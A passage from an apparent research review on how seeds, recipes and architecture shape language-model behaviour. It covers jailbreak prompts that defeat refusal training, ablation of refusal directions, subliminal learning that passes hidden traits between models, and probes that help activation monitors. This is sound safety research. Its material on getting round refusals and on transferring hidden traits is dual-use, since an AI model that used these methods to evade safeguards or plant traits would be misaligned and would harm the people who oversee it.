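Sellam and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate uncertainty when both the runs and the test examples are samples. It repeatedly draws random runs and examples, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. When researchers apply a change to every checkpoint, the method can pair each changed model with its own original, which cancels much of the variation between runs. Pairing works for fine-tuning but not for architecture, because two different designs can't start from the same checkpoint.

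The labels on these models aren't always reliable. PolyPythias includes variants that should differ from the original only in their starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that those weights did not differ, so the team had to pretrain two new models to make the comparison.

Average performance varies little between runs. On the tasks the models could do at all, van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among 50 runs, both 410-million-parameter models whose error jumped suddenly during training. Probes for linguistic information, such as parts of speech, also gave similar results across seeds. But models trained with different seeds often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between two seeds was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

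*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked this disagreement through training by comparing the next-token predictions of five seeds at each PolyPythias size. The seeds' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They diverged until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, and then slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Estimates of variation between runs that come from small models may therefore be too high for larger ones.

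Few studies of internal properties use these repeated runs. Carmichael's comparison of Pythia sizes, for example, rests mostly on one run per configuration.

### Which prompts defeat a model, and how often

Chang and colleagues used DataDecide to separate the effect of the run from that of the data. They started with 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data recipes (datasets with particular filtering and mixing) with three pretraining seeds each. They gave each model the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models with the same architecture.

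Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training, and a classifier judged which responses were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. For every pair of models, the team calculated the correlation *r* between the two models' failure rates across all the prompts.

A failure rate based on 20 responses is only an estimate, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

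corrected correlation = *r* / √(ρ₁ · ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' failure rates. To estimate a model's reliability, the team divided its responses into two halves and calculated the correlation *h* between the failure rates from each half. Twenty responses are more reliable than ten, so they then adjusted the result:

ρ = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

The main result, that copies of one run correlate more strongly than separate runs, was present before the correction. In one set of sixteen models, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.932 to 0.985 for copies of one run and from 0.778 to 0.823 for separate runs.

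| What the two models share, besides architecture and safety training | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The order of the three values was the same for all 25 recipes. On one recipe, the team found a similar gap between runs at both 150 million and 300 million parameters, and again after replacing the safety data. To check the classifier, they labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the classifier on the same responses.

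The correlation of 0.779 between models with different runs and data is weak evidence for an effect of architecture, because some prompts are harder for any model to refuse. The team tested this on 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 91 templates with one of 300 requests. When they removed the average effect of each template and each request, the gap between copies of one run and separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the agreement between separate runs therefore came from the prompts. The finding that data has a small effect is also limited in scope, because some of the recipes are the same source filtered differently.

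To study how often a model fails overall, Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failure rate over all the prompts, corrected for the classifier's errors, and divided the variance between models by source. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the interval for the data recipe is 12% to 70%), but data clearly matters more for the overall failure rate than for which prompts succeed.

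Both results can be true because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. Suppose one model fails on three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another fails 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The correlation is 1, but the second model's average is 20 percentage points higher. Researchers could attribute a model's failures mainly to its data if they measure averages, but mainly to the run if they compare individual prompts, so they have to specify which measure of the behaviour they are explaining.

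Both summaries can be misleading if they come from only one model per configuration. When Chang and colleagues ranked two data recipes by average failure rate, using one model from each recipe reversed the order given by all six models per recipe in 23.4% of comparisons. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on another copy of the same run 67% of the time, but on a separate run with the same data only 27% of the time.

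The pretraining run doesn't have the largest effect on every behaviour, however. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement in task predictions than changing the pretraining seed did.

### Reruns from the same seed

In DataDecide, the seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so either could explain why separate runs fail on different prompts. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. They also did two partial reruns, one with that model's starting weights and a second model's data order, and the other with the reverse. They gave all four new models the same post-training as before.

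| What the two base models share, besides data and architecture | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.985 |
| Starting weights and data order | 0.844 |
| Starting weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither, in the comparison with partial reruns | 0.823 |
| Neither, in the comparison with full reruns | 0.814 |

Repeating a run with the same seed produced models that were only slightly more alike than models from different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

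Accumulated rounding differences are probably the reason. In a separate test, the team started three runs from identical weights and seeds. The weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after step 100. At the end of a full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of two runs with different seeds were from each other.

The partial reruns can't rule out a small effect of starting weights or data order. There was only one rerun of each kind, and both correlations for a single shared factor compare a model trained on the original hardware with one trained on the team's own. The published intervals also reflect variation between prompts but not between base models. Still, the two post-trained copies share a finished base model, and the full reruns confirm that this is not the same as sharing a seed.

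### Internal properties across runs

Internal properties are harder to compare than behaviours such as failure rates, because separate runs may encode the same information along different directions. Chang and colleagues measured the refusal direction in twelve of their models. At a fixed layer and token position, the directions of two post-trained copies of the same run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. For separate runs with the same data, the average was −0.02, so the directions were unrelated.

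The runs may still refuse in similar ways. A transformer's residual stream has no built-in axes for particular concepts, so two runs can learn similar structures with different orientations. To test this, Chang and colleagues rotated one run's activations to match another's, as Billa did for models before and after fine-tuning. They then removed another run's refusal direction from each of the twelve models and measured the loss of refusals, on a scale where removing the model's own direction counts as 1. The average effect was 0.003 without rotation and 0.903 with it.

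However, the rotation relied partly on the chat template. About half of the activations used to fit the rotation came from template tokens that appear in every prompt. When the team left those tokens out, the rotated direction no longer aligned well with the directions of the first base model's copies.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found a similar pattern in nine Pythia runs with 70 million parameters. At most layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations less accurately than predicting the average activation would have. After rotation, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. McCann argues that separate runs compute the same function in rotated coordinates, but this claim is stronger than the evidence, because even after rotation, the activity of individual latents correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average between runs.

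Chang and colleagues also found differences that rotation can't explain. They measured how far each prompt's activation extends along the model's own refusal direction, which gives one number per prompt and requires no alignment between models. These numbers had corrected correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between copies of one run, but only 0.42 to 0.67 between separate runs with the same data. The gap depended heavily on the layer and token position, falling from 0.401 at the fixed position to 0.101 at each model's most effective position.

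Separate runs also use different numbers of attention heads for the same task. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters and 144 heads each. In one task, the model reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it must predict the other. The team replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those heads' outputs on a second sentence that had a different answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this switched the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts.

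All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate, but the smallest sufficient set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the team found had five heads. The 90% cutoff makes these counts somewhat unstable. During one run, the count changed twelve times between successive checkpoints while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. But the cutoff doesn't fully explain the differences between runs, since the best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

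He and colleagues got a more consistent result with five models that have GPT-2 small's architecture and differ from each other only in random seed. Each needed two heads for this task, while the original GPT-2 small needed three. This suggests that the difference comes from the training recipe rather than chance, although there is only one original to compare.

Some internal properties appear at the same point in training across seeds but in different parts of the network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every run, and their growth curves correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size, but their positions in the network varied considerably. Biderman and colleagues cite a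 similar finding for heads that help a model distinguish between senses of a word, which appear in different layers depending on the seed.

Earlier training can fix these positions. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. When three runs started from the same random weights in the body of the network, they shared no induction heads. When they started from a body already trained on English, more than 80% of the heads found in either of two runs were in both. The runs also differed in tokeniser and token embeddings, so this was a harder test than changing only the seed. The result suggests that siblings have important heads in the same places mainly because they inherited them from a shared base.

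### Traits that pass between related models

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered another effect of shared weights, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no references to cats. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference transferred when teacher and student had the same base model, but largely failed to transfer otherwise.

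Their theory explains why shared starting weights could matter. In a simplified version, teacher and student both start from the same weights, and a small update Δ gives the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. A training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

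η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own update is

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's update, even if the text is unrelated to the trait. Models that start from different weights have different sensitivities, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theory gives no reason to expect a trait to pass between models that share only an architecture.

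*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested which shared features are necessary, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters and DataDecide models with 1 billion. The team trained many students with different settings and compared them with control students, which learned from numbers written by a teacher without the trait. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control, and their median gain.

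| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| DataDecide: the same base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| DataDecide: starting weights, but not dataset | 37% | 2.1 |
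| DataDecide: dataset, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| DataDecide: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and DataDecide) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was well above chance in every row, so it doesn't require any of these shared features. But it was much stronger when teacher and student had the same base model. Sharing only the starting weights helped in Pythia but not in DataDecide, where Chang and colleagues also found no detectable effect of starting weights on failed refusals.

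Some of the transfer may depend on simple patterns that many models can pick up. The team replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no meaningful order. When teacher and student shared a base model, these random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in DataDecide. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. The team also reproduced the effect by training all of a model's weights, so it doesn't require LoRA.

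Other studies from 2026 mostly found little or no transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no general transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen student improved at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron student did not.

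Because of subliminal learning, finding a trait in two sibling models also doesn't prove that their base model had it. Developers often train one model on text that another has written. If both come from the same base, the trait could have passed between them this way after pretraining, even if it never appeared in the text.

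## Different architectures trained with one recipe

Sibling models can rule out architecture as the cause of a difference but can never show that it was the cause. To attribute a property to architecture, researchers have to train different architectures with the same recipe. They also need to train each architecture several times to distinguish its effect from chance.

Keeping the recipe fixed across architectures is difficult. Networks of different shapes can't start from identical weights, and a learning rate that suits one design may work badly for another. Using the same settings for every design may favour one of them, but if researchers tune the settings for each design, the recipes are no longer quite the same.

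### Two explanations that needed correcting

Around 2021, several groups reported that transformers for image recognition were more robust than convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across an image. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons used models of different sizes with different training. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a transformer of similar size, DeiT-S. Their accuracies on ordinary images were 76.9% and 76.8%.

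In one test, an attacker covered parts of each image with textured patches. The transformer classified 47.7% of the images correctly, and the convolutional network, ResNet-50, classified 19.7% correctly. But only the transformer had trained on heavily altered images, including some with a piece of another image pasted in. Training ResNet-50 with two of the same kinds of alteration raised its accuracy to 52.4%, so the transformer's advantage came from its training recipe.

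Bai and colleagues also trained both models on images designed to fool them, then tested them on new images of this kind. The transformer scored 40.32% and ResNet-50 scored 32.26%. Replacing ReLU, a simple function inside ResNet-50, with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, closed the gap by raising ResNet-50's score to 40.27%. They describe this change as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but the function is part of the network's fixed design. The result therefore attributes the gap to a different part of the architecture, not to training.

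Identical training would not have been a fair test here either, because each design needed some settings of its own. ResNet-50's training collapsed under the transformer's optimiser, and the transformer's score fell to 31.9% under ResNet-50's recipe.

One gap remained on a set of difficult natural photographs, where the transformer scored 12.2% and the best recipe Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 raised its score only from 3.2% to 6.3%. They attributed the remaining difference to the transformer's self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) discusses that claim and recommends re-evaluating the comparison. The two networks differ in much more than self-attention, so the gap is better evidence for an effect of architecture as a whole than for an effect of self-attention.

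The other case concerns many large language models, in which a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest. These outliers make it harder to quantise a model, or store its numbers with fewer bits, because the limited set of storable values has to cover a wider range. Earlier researchers had reported that the outliers emerge once a model reaches about 6.7 billion parameters, which made them look like a consequence of scale.

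Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, kept one architecture and varied the optimisation. In models with 6 billion parameters, they varied the weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every step), the 16-bit number format and two other settings. Quantising the model to 8 bits lowered its performance by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1, and by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001. The error from quantising the activations was 6.9 times as large with fp16 as with bfloat16. They then used the best settings to train a model with 52 billion parameters, which lost about 0.25% of its performance when quantised. OPT-66B, a published model of similar size, had lost about 42% on a few of the same tasks.

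These results show that scale alone doesn't make a model hard to quantise, but they are less direct evidence about outliers. When Ahmadian and colleagues counted outlier coordinates using the earlier researchers' threshold, they found none in any of their variants, and the counts at looser thresholds had no clear relation to the damage. They also never varied the architecture, which they list as a limitation, so they could not say whether it also mattered.

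Later work suggests that both matter. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a partly trained model with and without weight decay. The typical size of the activations kept rising without weight decay, but with it the size fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the largest activations was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the weight decay. If that rule held over the range Ahmadian and colleagues tested, a hundredfold increase in weight decay would make the peak ten times smaller.

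Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, examined where each block of a network normalises its activations. Most current models use "pre-norm", which normalises the input to each block but lets the residual stream grow. Changing this arrangement can suppress the outliers without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different change, giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the outliers reappeared inside that channel.

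Design and optimiser can also interact. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared combinations of the two and found a design that kept outliers small at 7 billion parameters while matching the usual design's error. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) tested the Muon optimiser with two replacements for normalisation layers and found that it interacted with only one of them.

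### Observability in the Pythia models

Carmichael makes the broadest recent claim for architecture, stating in the paper's title that it "determines observability". The motive is practical, since a monitor that reads a model's activations can catch confident errors only if the activations contain some sign of them that isn't in the output.

Carmichael measures this in three steps. For each token *i*, let ℓᵢ be the model's loss (its error on that token), *p*ᵢ the highest probability it gave to any token, and ‖*h*ᵢ‖ the length of its activation at one layer. A linear regression first predicts ℓᵢ from *p*ᵢ and ‖*h*ᵢ‖, and each token gets the label 1 if its loss was higher than predicted and 0 otherwise. A linear probe then learns to predict the label from the activation, which gives each token a score *s*ᵢ. Finally, on text that the probe did not train on, Carmichael converts all four quantities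 to ranks and calculates

observability = corr(*r*ₛ, *r*ₗ)

Here *r*ₛ is the residual from a linear regression of the ranked probe scores on the ranks of *p* and ‖*h*‖, and *r*ₗ is the corresponding residual for the ranked losses. The result is a partial rank correlation.

The correction lowered the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289 in the smallest GPT-2 model, and removed 60% of the correlation on average across 14 models. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as a collapse of the signal, because random and poorly trained probes can score close to that. A stricter score also removes whatever a small network can predict about the loss from the final layer's activations.

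The Pythia models share their data, tokeniser, type of optimiser and general schedule. The table gives both scores for each, averaged over seven probes.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Width | Observability | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| **410M** | **24** | **16** | **1,024** | **0.105** | **0.043** |
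| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| **1.4B** | **24** | **16** | **2,048** | **0.106** | **0.003** |
| **1.4B, deduplicated data** | **24** | **16** | **2,048** | **0.100** | **−0.012** |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads have the lowest scores, and every other model scores about twice as high or higher. The 1.4B model is 3.5 times the size of the 410M model but scores almost the same. The 1B model is between them in size but scores much higher, which Carmichael takes as evidence that size isn't the cause.

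Carmichael also followed the 1B and 1.4B models through training. They have the same width, so the probes used activations of the same length. The perplexity in the table below measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

| Step | 1B: perplexity | 1B: observability | 1.4B: perplexity | 1.4B: observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,424.9 | 0.315 | 1,660.9 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 139.4 | 0.303 | 136.3 | 0.314 |
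| 2,000 | 62.6 | 0.288 | 61.8 | 0.231 |
| 4,000 | 41.0 | 0.226 | 40.3 | 0.254 |
| 8,000 | 32.3 | 0.242 | 30.4 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

Both models have a strong signal early in training, so the 1.4B model's design doesn't prevent the signal from forming. Both lose most of it by step 16,000. The 1B model then recovers it, but the 1.4B model does so only briefly. Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether training preserves or erases the signal.

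### Testing the claim in the title

Taken literally, the title is false, as the gap between Mistral 7B (0.313) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.093) already suggested. Pythia 6.9B has the same depth, head count and width as both of them but scores 0.240. The three models differ in some finer design details, so comparing them doesn't isolate the recipe, but a rule based only on depth, head count and width can't produce three different scores.

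Carmichael makes a narrower causal claim, that under Pythia's recipe, having 24 layers and 16 heads causes the collapse. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so depth and head count are perfectly confounded. Carmichael acknowledges this and therefore refers to a "configuration class" instead of naming either one. Separating their effects would take two new models, one with 24 layers and a different number of heads and one with 16 heads and a different depth.

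The recipe isn't entirely fixed either. Pythia's learning rate and batch size change with model size. A setting that changes steadily with size would not, by itself, lower the scores at 410M and 1.4B but not at 1B. This argument depends on the 1B model, which is also the one that Pythia's developers trained in bfloat16. Without it, the low scores cover a single range of sizes from 410M to 1.4B, and size or anything that changes with it could be responsible. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the number format can greatly affect a model's activations, so it is a serious alternative explanation here.

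*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) uses the Pythia models to predict how outliers grow during training, based on a model's depth, width and head count. These dimensions vary with each other and with the training settings, so their separate effects are hard to identify.

The statistical evidence is thin. Carmichael compared the average score of each possible pair of models with the average of the other six. Of the 28 pairs, the 410M and 1.4B models give the largest gap, so *p* = 1/28, or 0.036. With eight models, this test can't give a smaller value, however strong the effect.

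Even that value assumes that someone had singled out 24 layers and 16 heads before seeing the scores. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also have the same number of layers and heads as each other. If the hypothesis is only that models with the same configuration get similar scores, two of the 28 pairs could have supported it, and the probability that the two lowest scores belong to one of those pairs by chance is 2/28, or about 0.07.

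Carmichael's small error bars don't show how much scores would vary between networks with the same design and recipe. The seven seeds behind each score set the starting weights of the probe, not the language model. At 410M, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.001 across probes, which shows only that the measurement of that one network is precise.

The checkpoints suggest the variation could be considerable. The 1.4B model's score rose from 0.113 at step 32,000 to 0.214 at step 64,000, then fell to 0.125 by step 128,000. Both models would have counted as collapsed at step 16,000, and neither would have at step 64,000. The final gap of 0.140 is only slightly larger than the largest of the later swings. If a score can change by 0.1 within one run, separate runs might well finish that far apart.

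The gap also depends on how the comparison matches the two models. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, argue that researchers should compare architectures when they predict the training distribution equally well, not after equal numbers of steps. Any remaining difference is then less likely to come from one model having learned more. Using this method, they found that transformers with unusually wide feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, did worse than ordinary transformers on most other tasks.

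Carmichael's checkpoints allow a rough version of the same comparison. The 1B model ends with a perplexity of 20.6 and a score of 0.246. The 1.4B model reached the same perplexity at step 64,000, when its score was 0.214, so the gap is only 0.032. But at perplexities of about 23 and 25, the gaps are 0.144 and 0.129. The difference therefore remains when the models are matched by perplexity, but the final figure depends heavily on where each run stopped. Matched checkpoints also come from different points in the learning-rate schedule, which may itself affect the score.

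Carmichael answers several other objections well. The 1.4B model trained on deduplicated data is the closest the study has to a second run of the same design, and it collapsed too. No layer of the final 410M or 1.4B model scores much above 0.10, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the low scores. The signal also doesn't seem to be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. On a separate set of test data, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the score from 0.126 to 0.139 at 410M and from 0.129 to 0.172 at 1.4B. Both stayed below 0.21, roughly where the range of healthy Pythia models begins.

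The probes might also have had too little training data, but this seems an unlikely explanation. In one small Qwen model, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.215 when Carmichael increased the data from 450 to 600 tokens per dimension of the activations (the standard amount is 350). But Carmichael reports that the collapsed models still score low with well over the total number of tokens Qwen needed, citing more than a million for each of the two collapsed Llama models. Pythia 410M would get only about 358,000 tokens at the standard rate, which is less than Qwen needed, but the 70M and 160M models score well on even fewer.

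These defences show that the low scores are real features of the networks Carmichael measured. Of these, only the deduplicated run also addresses whether the design would produce the same result again.

Training Carmichael's probes on the finished PolyPythias models, which include ten runs per size, could answer part of that question without any new pretraining. McClendon and colleagues compared three of the 410M runs and found that no two shared any of their three largest outlier coordinates, so at least one internal property of this design differs a great deal between seeds.

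If all ten runs at 410M scored near 0.10, and those at 160M stayed well above 0.21, chance would no longer plausibly explain the 410M result. If the 410M runs were spread between 0.10 and 0.30, the collapse would be due to chance in particular runs, and the case for architecture would lose most of its support. Neither result would separate the effect of depth from that of head count or model size. The largest PolyPythias models have 410M parameters, so they also can't show whether the 1B model's recovery would happen again.

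### Twenty-six designs with the same data

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran a much better controlled comparison in *Cracks in the Foundation*, though they studied a behaviour instead of an internal property. They wanted to know why some models adapt to long texts more easily than others. They pretrained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, called OlmPool, on 140 billion tokens each, then trained them on another 10 billion tokens of long text. Every model received the same data in the same order, with the same tokeniser, learning rate and schedule. The models also started from the same weights where their shapes allowed.

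The team varied four choices that developers of the Olmo, Llama and Qwen models have made differently:

- whether several attention heads share part of their machinery to save memory (grouped-query attention);
- whether most layers can look back only 4,096 tokens (sliding-window attention);
- how the network normalises its activations, including an extra step inside attention called QK norm;
- whether pretraining used texts of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

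Bertsch and colleagues call all four architectural, although one of them, the length of the training texts, is part of the training recipe. Scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at a length of 32,000 tokens.

Most single changes had small effects. Shorter training texts and sliding windows each lowered scores by one or two points on average, while a change in normalisation lowered them by about four points in a Llama-style model and six in an Olmo-style one. Combinations of changes could lower scores much more. Adding sliding windows lowered scores by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. This interaction of about 8 points is far larger than the effect of sliding windows alone.

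The ordinary measures of pretraining were weak predictors of the models' later scores on long texts. Training loss explained 29% of the variation in those scores, and the average on 16 standard benchmarks explained 17%. The number of unfavourable choices a model had, out of the four, explained 67%. The differences remained after 50 billion tokens of training on long text instead of 10 billion, and in two designs that the team pretrained for longer.

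Llama 3 adapts well to long texts, but Meta has not disclosed its pretraining data, so the released model can't show whether the data or the design is responsible. For OlmPool, Bertsch and colleagues trained the Llama 3 design on their own data, and it was one of the best in the pool. They conclude that its advantage is mainly architectural. The experiment shows that the design works well without Meta's data, and better than the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 designs under the same recipe, but it can't show how much Meta's data adds.

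Bertsch and colleagues reused starting weights and data order to make their models more comparable, but reruns by Chang and colleagues suggest that this does little to make two runs alike. Effects of one or two points may therefore be hard to distinguish from variation between runs. The 9-point drop is more convincing because it is an average over several pairs of models.

### Sweeping learning rates instead of seeds

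A fixed learning rate can put one design at a disadvantage, and repeating large runs is expensive. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens cost roughly $100,000 per run in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), so the study trained each design at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating it with new seeds. Like a second seed, a second learning rate shows whether a result holds up in another run, but it also shows whether the result depends on the learning rate.

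The study covers 64 models trained from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Its main subject is the Canon layer, a small addition that mixes each token's activation with those of the three tokens before it:

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃

Here *h*ₜ is the activation at position *t*, each *w* is a learned list of numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to a transformer's parameters.

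Allen-Zhu compared a Llama-style transformer with and without Canon layers in four settings, with two learning rates for each version. The two models in each pair had the same data, data order, seed and schedule. In every setting, the worse of the two Canon models had a higher average on 13 benchmarks than the better of the two ordinary models.

If Canon layers made no difference, the models with them would have a 1/6 chance of taking the top two of four places in any one setting. If the settings are independent, the chance of this in all four is 1/1,296. That would be stronger statistical evidence than Carmichael's test could have given, because its p-value could not have gone below 1/28.

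The gains are modest, at 0.8 to 1.5 points when each version uses its best learning rate on each task. They can't all be attributed to Canon layers, because the Canon models also used a different version of the transformer's system for tracking token positions.

Two architectures may look the same only because the training run was too short to separate them. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, well-tuned designs scored so similarly that most differences disappeared, including most of the gains from Canon layers. The differences became measurable at 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

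A poorly chosen test can hide a difference between architectures too. Allen-Zhu also trained "linear" models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Some of these matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge stored in a model's weights. The two kinds of architecture are about equally good at that. But when the models had to retrieve a birth year from one of a few short statements scattered among 500 unrelated tokens, every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size.

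### Three architectures on the same sequences

None of these studies repeats every design with several pretraining seeds. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) did so with much smaller models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a Pythia-style transformer and two designs without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV, using the same six seeds for each. All the models had between 130 and 169 million parameters and used the same tokeniser. Models with the same seed were trained on the same sequences at the same steps. They saved 73 checkpoints of each of the 18 models.

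They then recorded the probability that every checkpoint assigned to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher between any two models at the same step, whether the models differed in seed, architecture or both. The predictions of all three architectures also went through the same phases, first reflecting how common each word is, then which words tend to come after the previous one, then longer and longer sequences.

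This is good evidence that the choice between these designs has little effect on the broad course of early learning. The researchers could compare differences between architectures with differences between seeds, which Carmichael could not do. But some words are easier to predict than others for any competent model, and that alone produces a high correlation, as it did with the prompts that Chang and colleagues used. Three simple measures based on word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities. Even with a correlation of 0.93, the architectures could therefore differ in abilities that these measures don't capture.

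Michaelov and colleagues also measured only what the models predict, so their result doesn't show that the networks work the same way inside. Training lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Carmichael's two Pythia designs had seen that much text by step 1,000, when their observability scores were still close, at 0.303 and 0.314. The large difference between them appeared only later in training.

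## Errors that come from searching over layers, strengths and prompts

Many of the scores in these comparisons come from sweeps over layers, steering strengths or prompts. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, and when researchers compare two related models, that luck cancels out only if they searched both in the same way.

### How a search creates a difference

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether post-training made a model easier to steer. They try a steering vector on the chat model at 32 layers and 8 strengths, 256 settings in all, and measure how many percentage points it adds to the rate of some behaviour. Each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The vector actually has no effect on either model at any setting.

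If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 256 measurements is on average about 2.8 standard errors above the true value:

best score on the chat model ≈ 0 + 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 points

The team then tries the winning layer and strength on the base model, where the score averages 0 because they didn't choose the setting for its score there. The vector seems to move the chat model by 8.4 points and the base model not at all, so the team concludes that post-training made the difference. A standard significance test would support them, because a score 2.8 standard errors above zero has a p-value of about 0.005. But that p-value is only right for a single setting chosen in advance, and the team picked the best of 256.

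Real layers aren't independent, because each one changes the residual stream only a little. A vector that happens to do well at layer 15 will probably do well at layer 16 too. If the 256 settings vary only as much as 10 independent ones would, the best score averages about 4.6 points. The team can remove the error completely by keeping the winning setting and measuring it again on new prompts, where the chat model's score also averages 0.

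| How the team searches (invented example) | Chat model | Base model | False difference |
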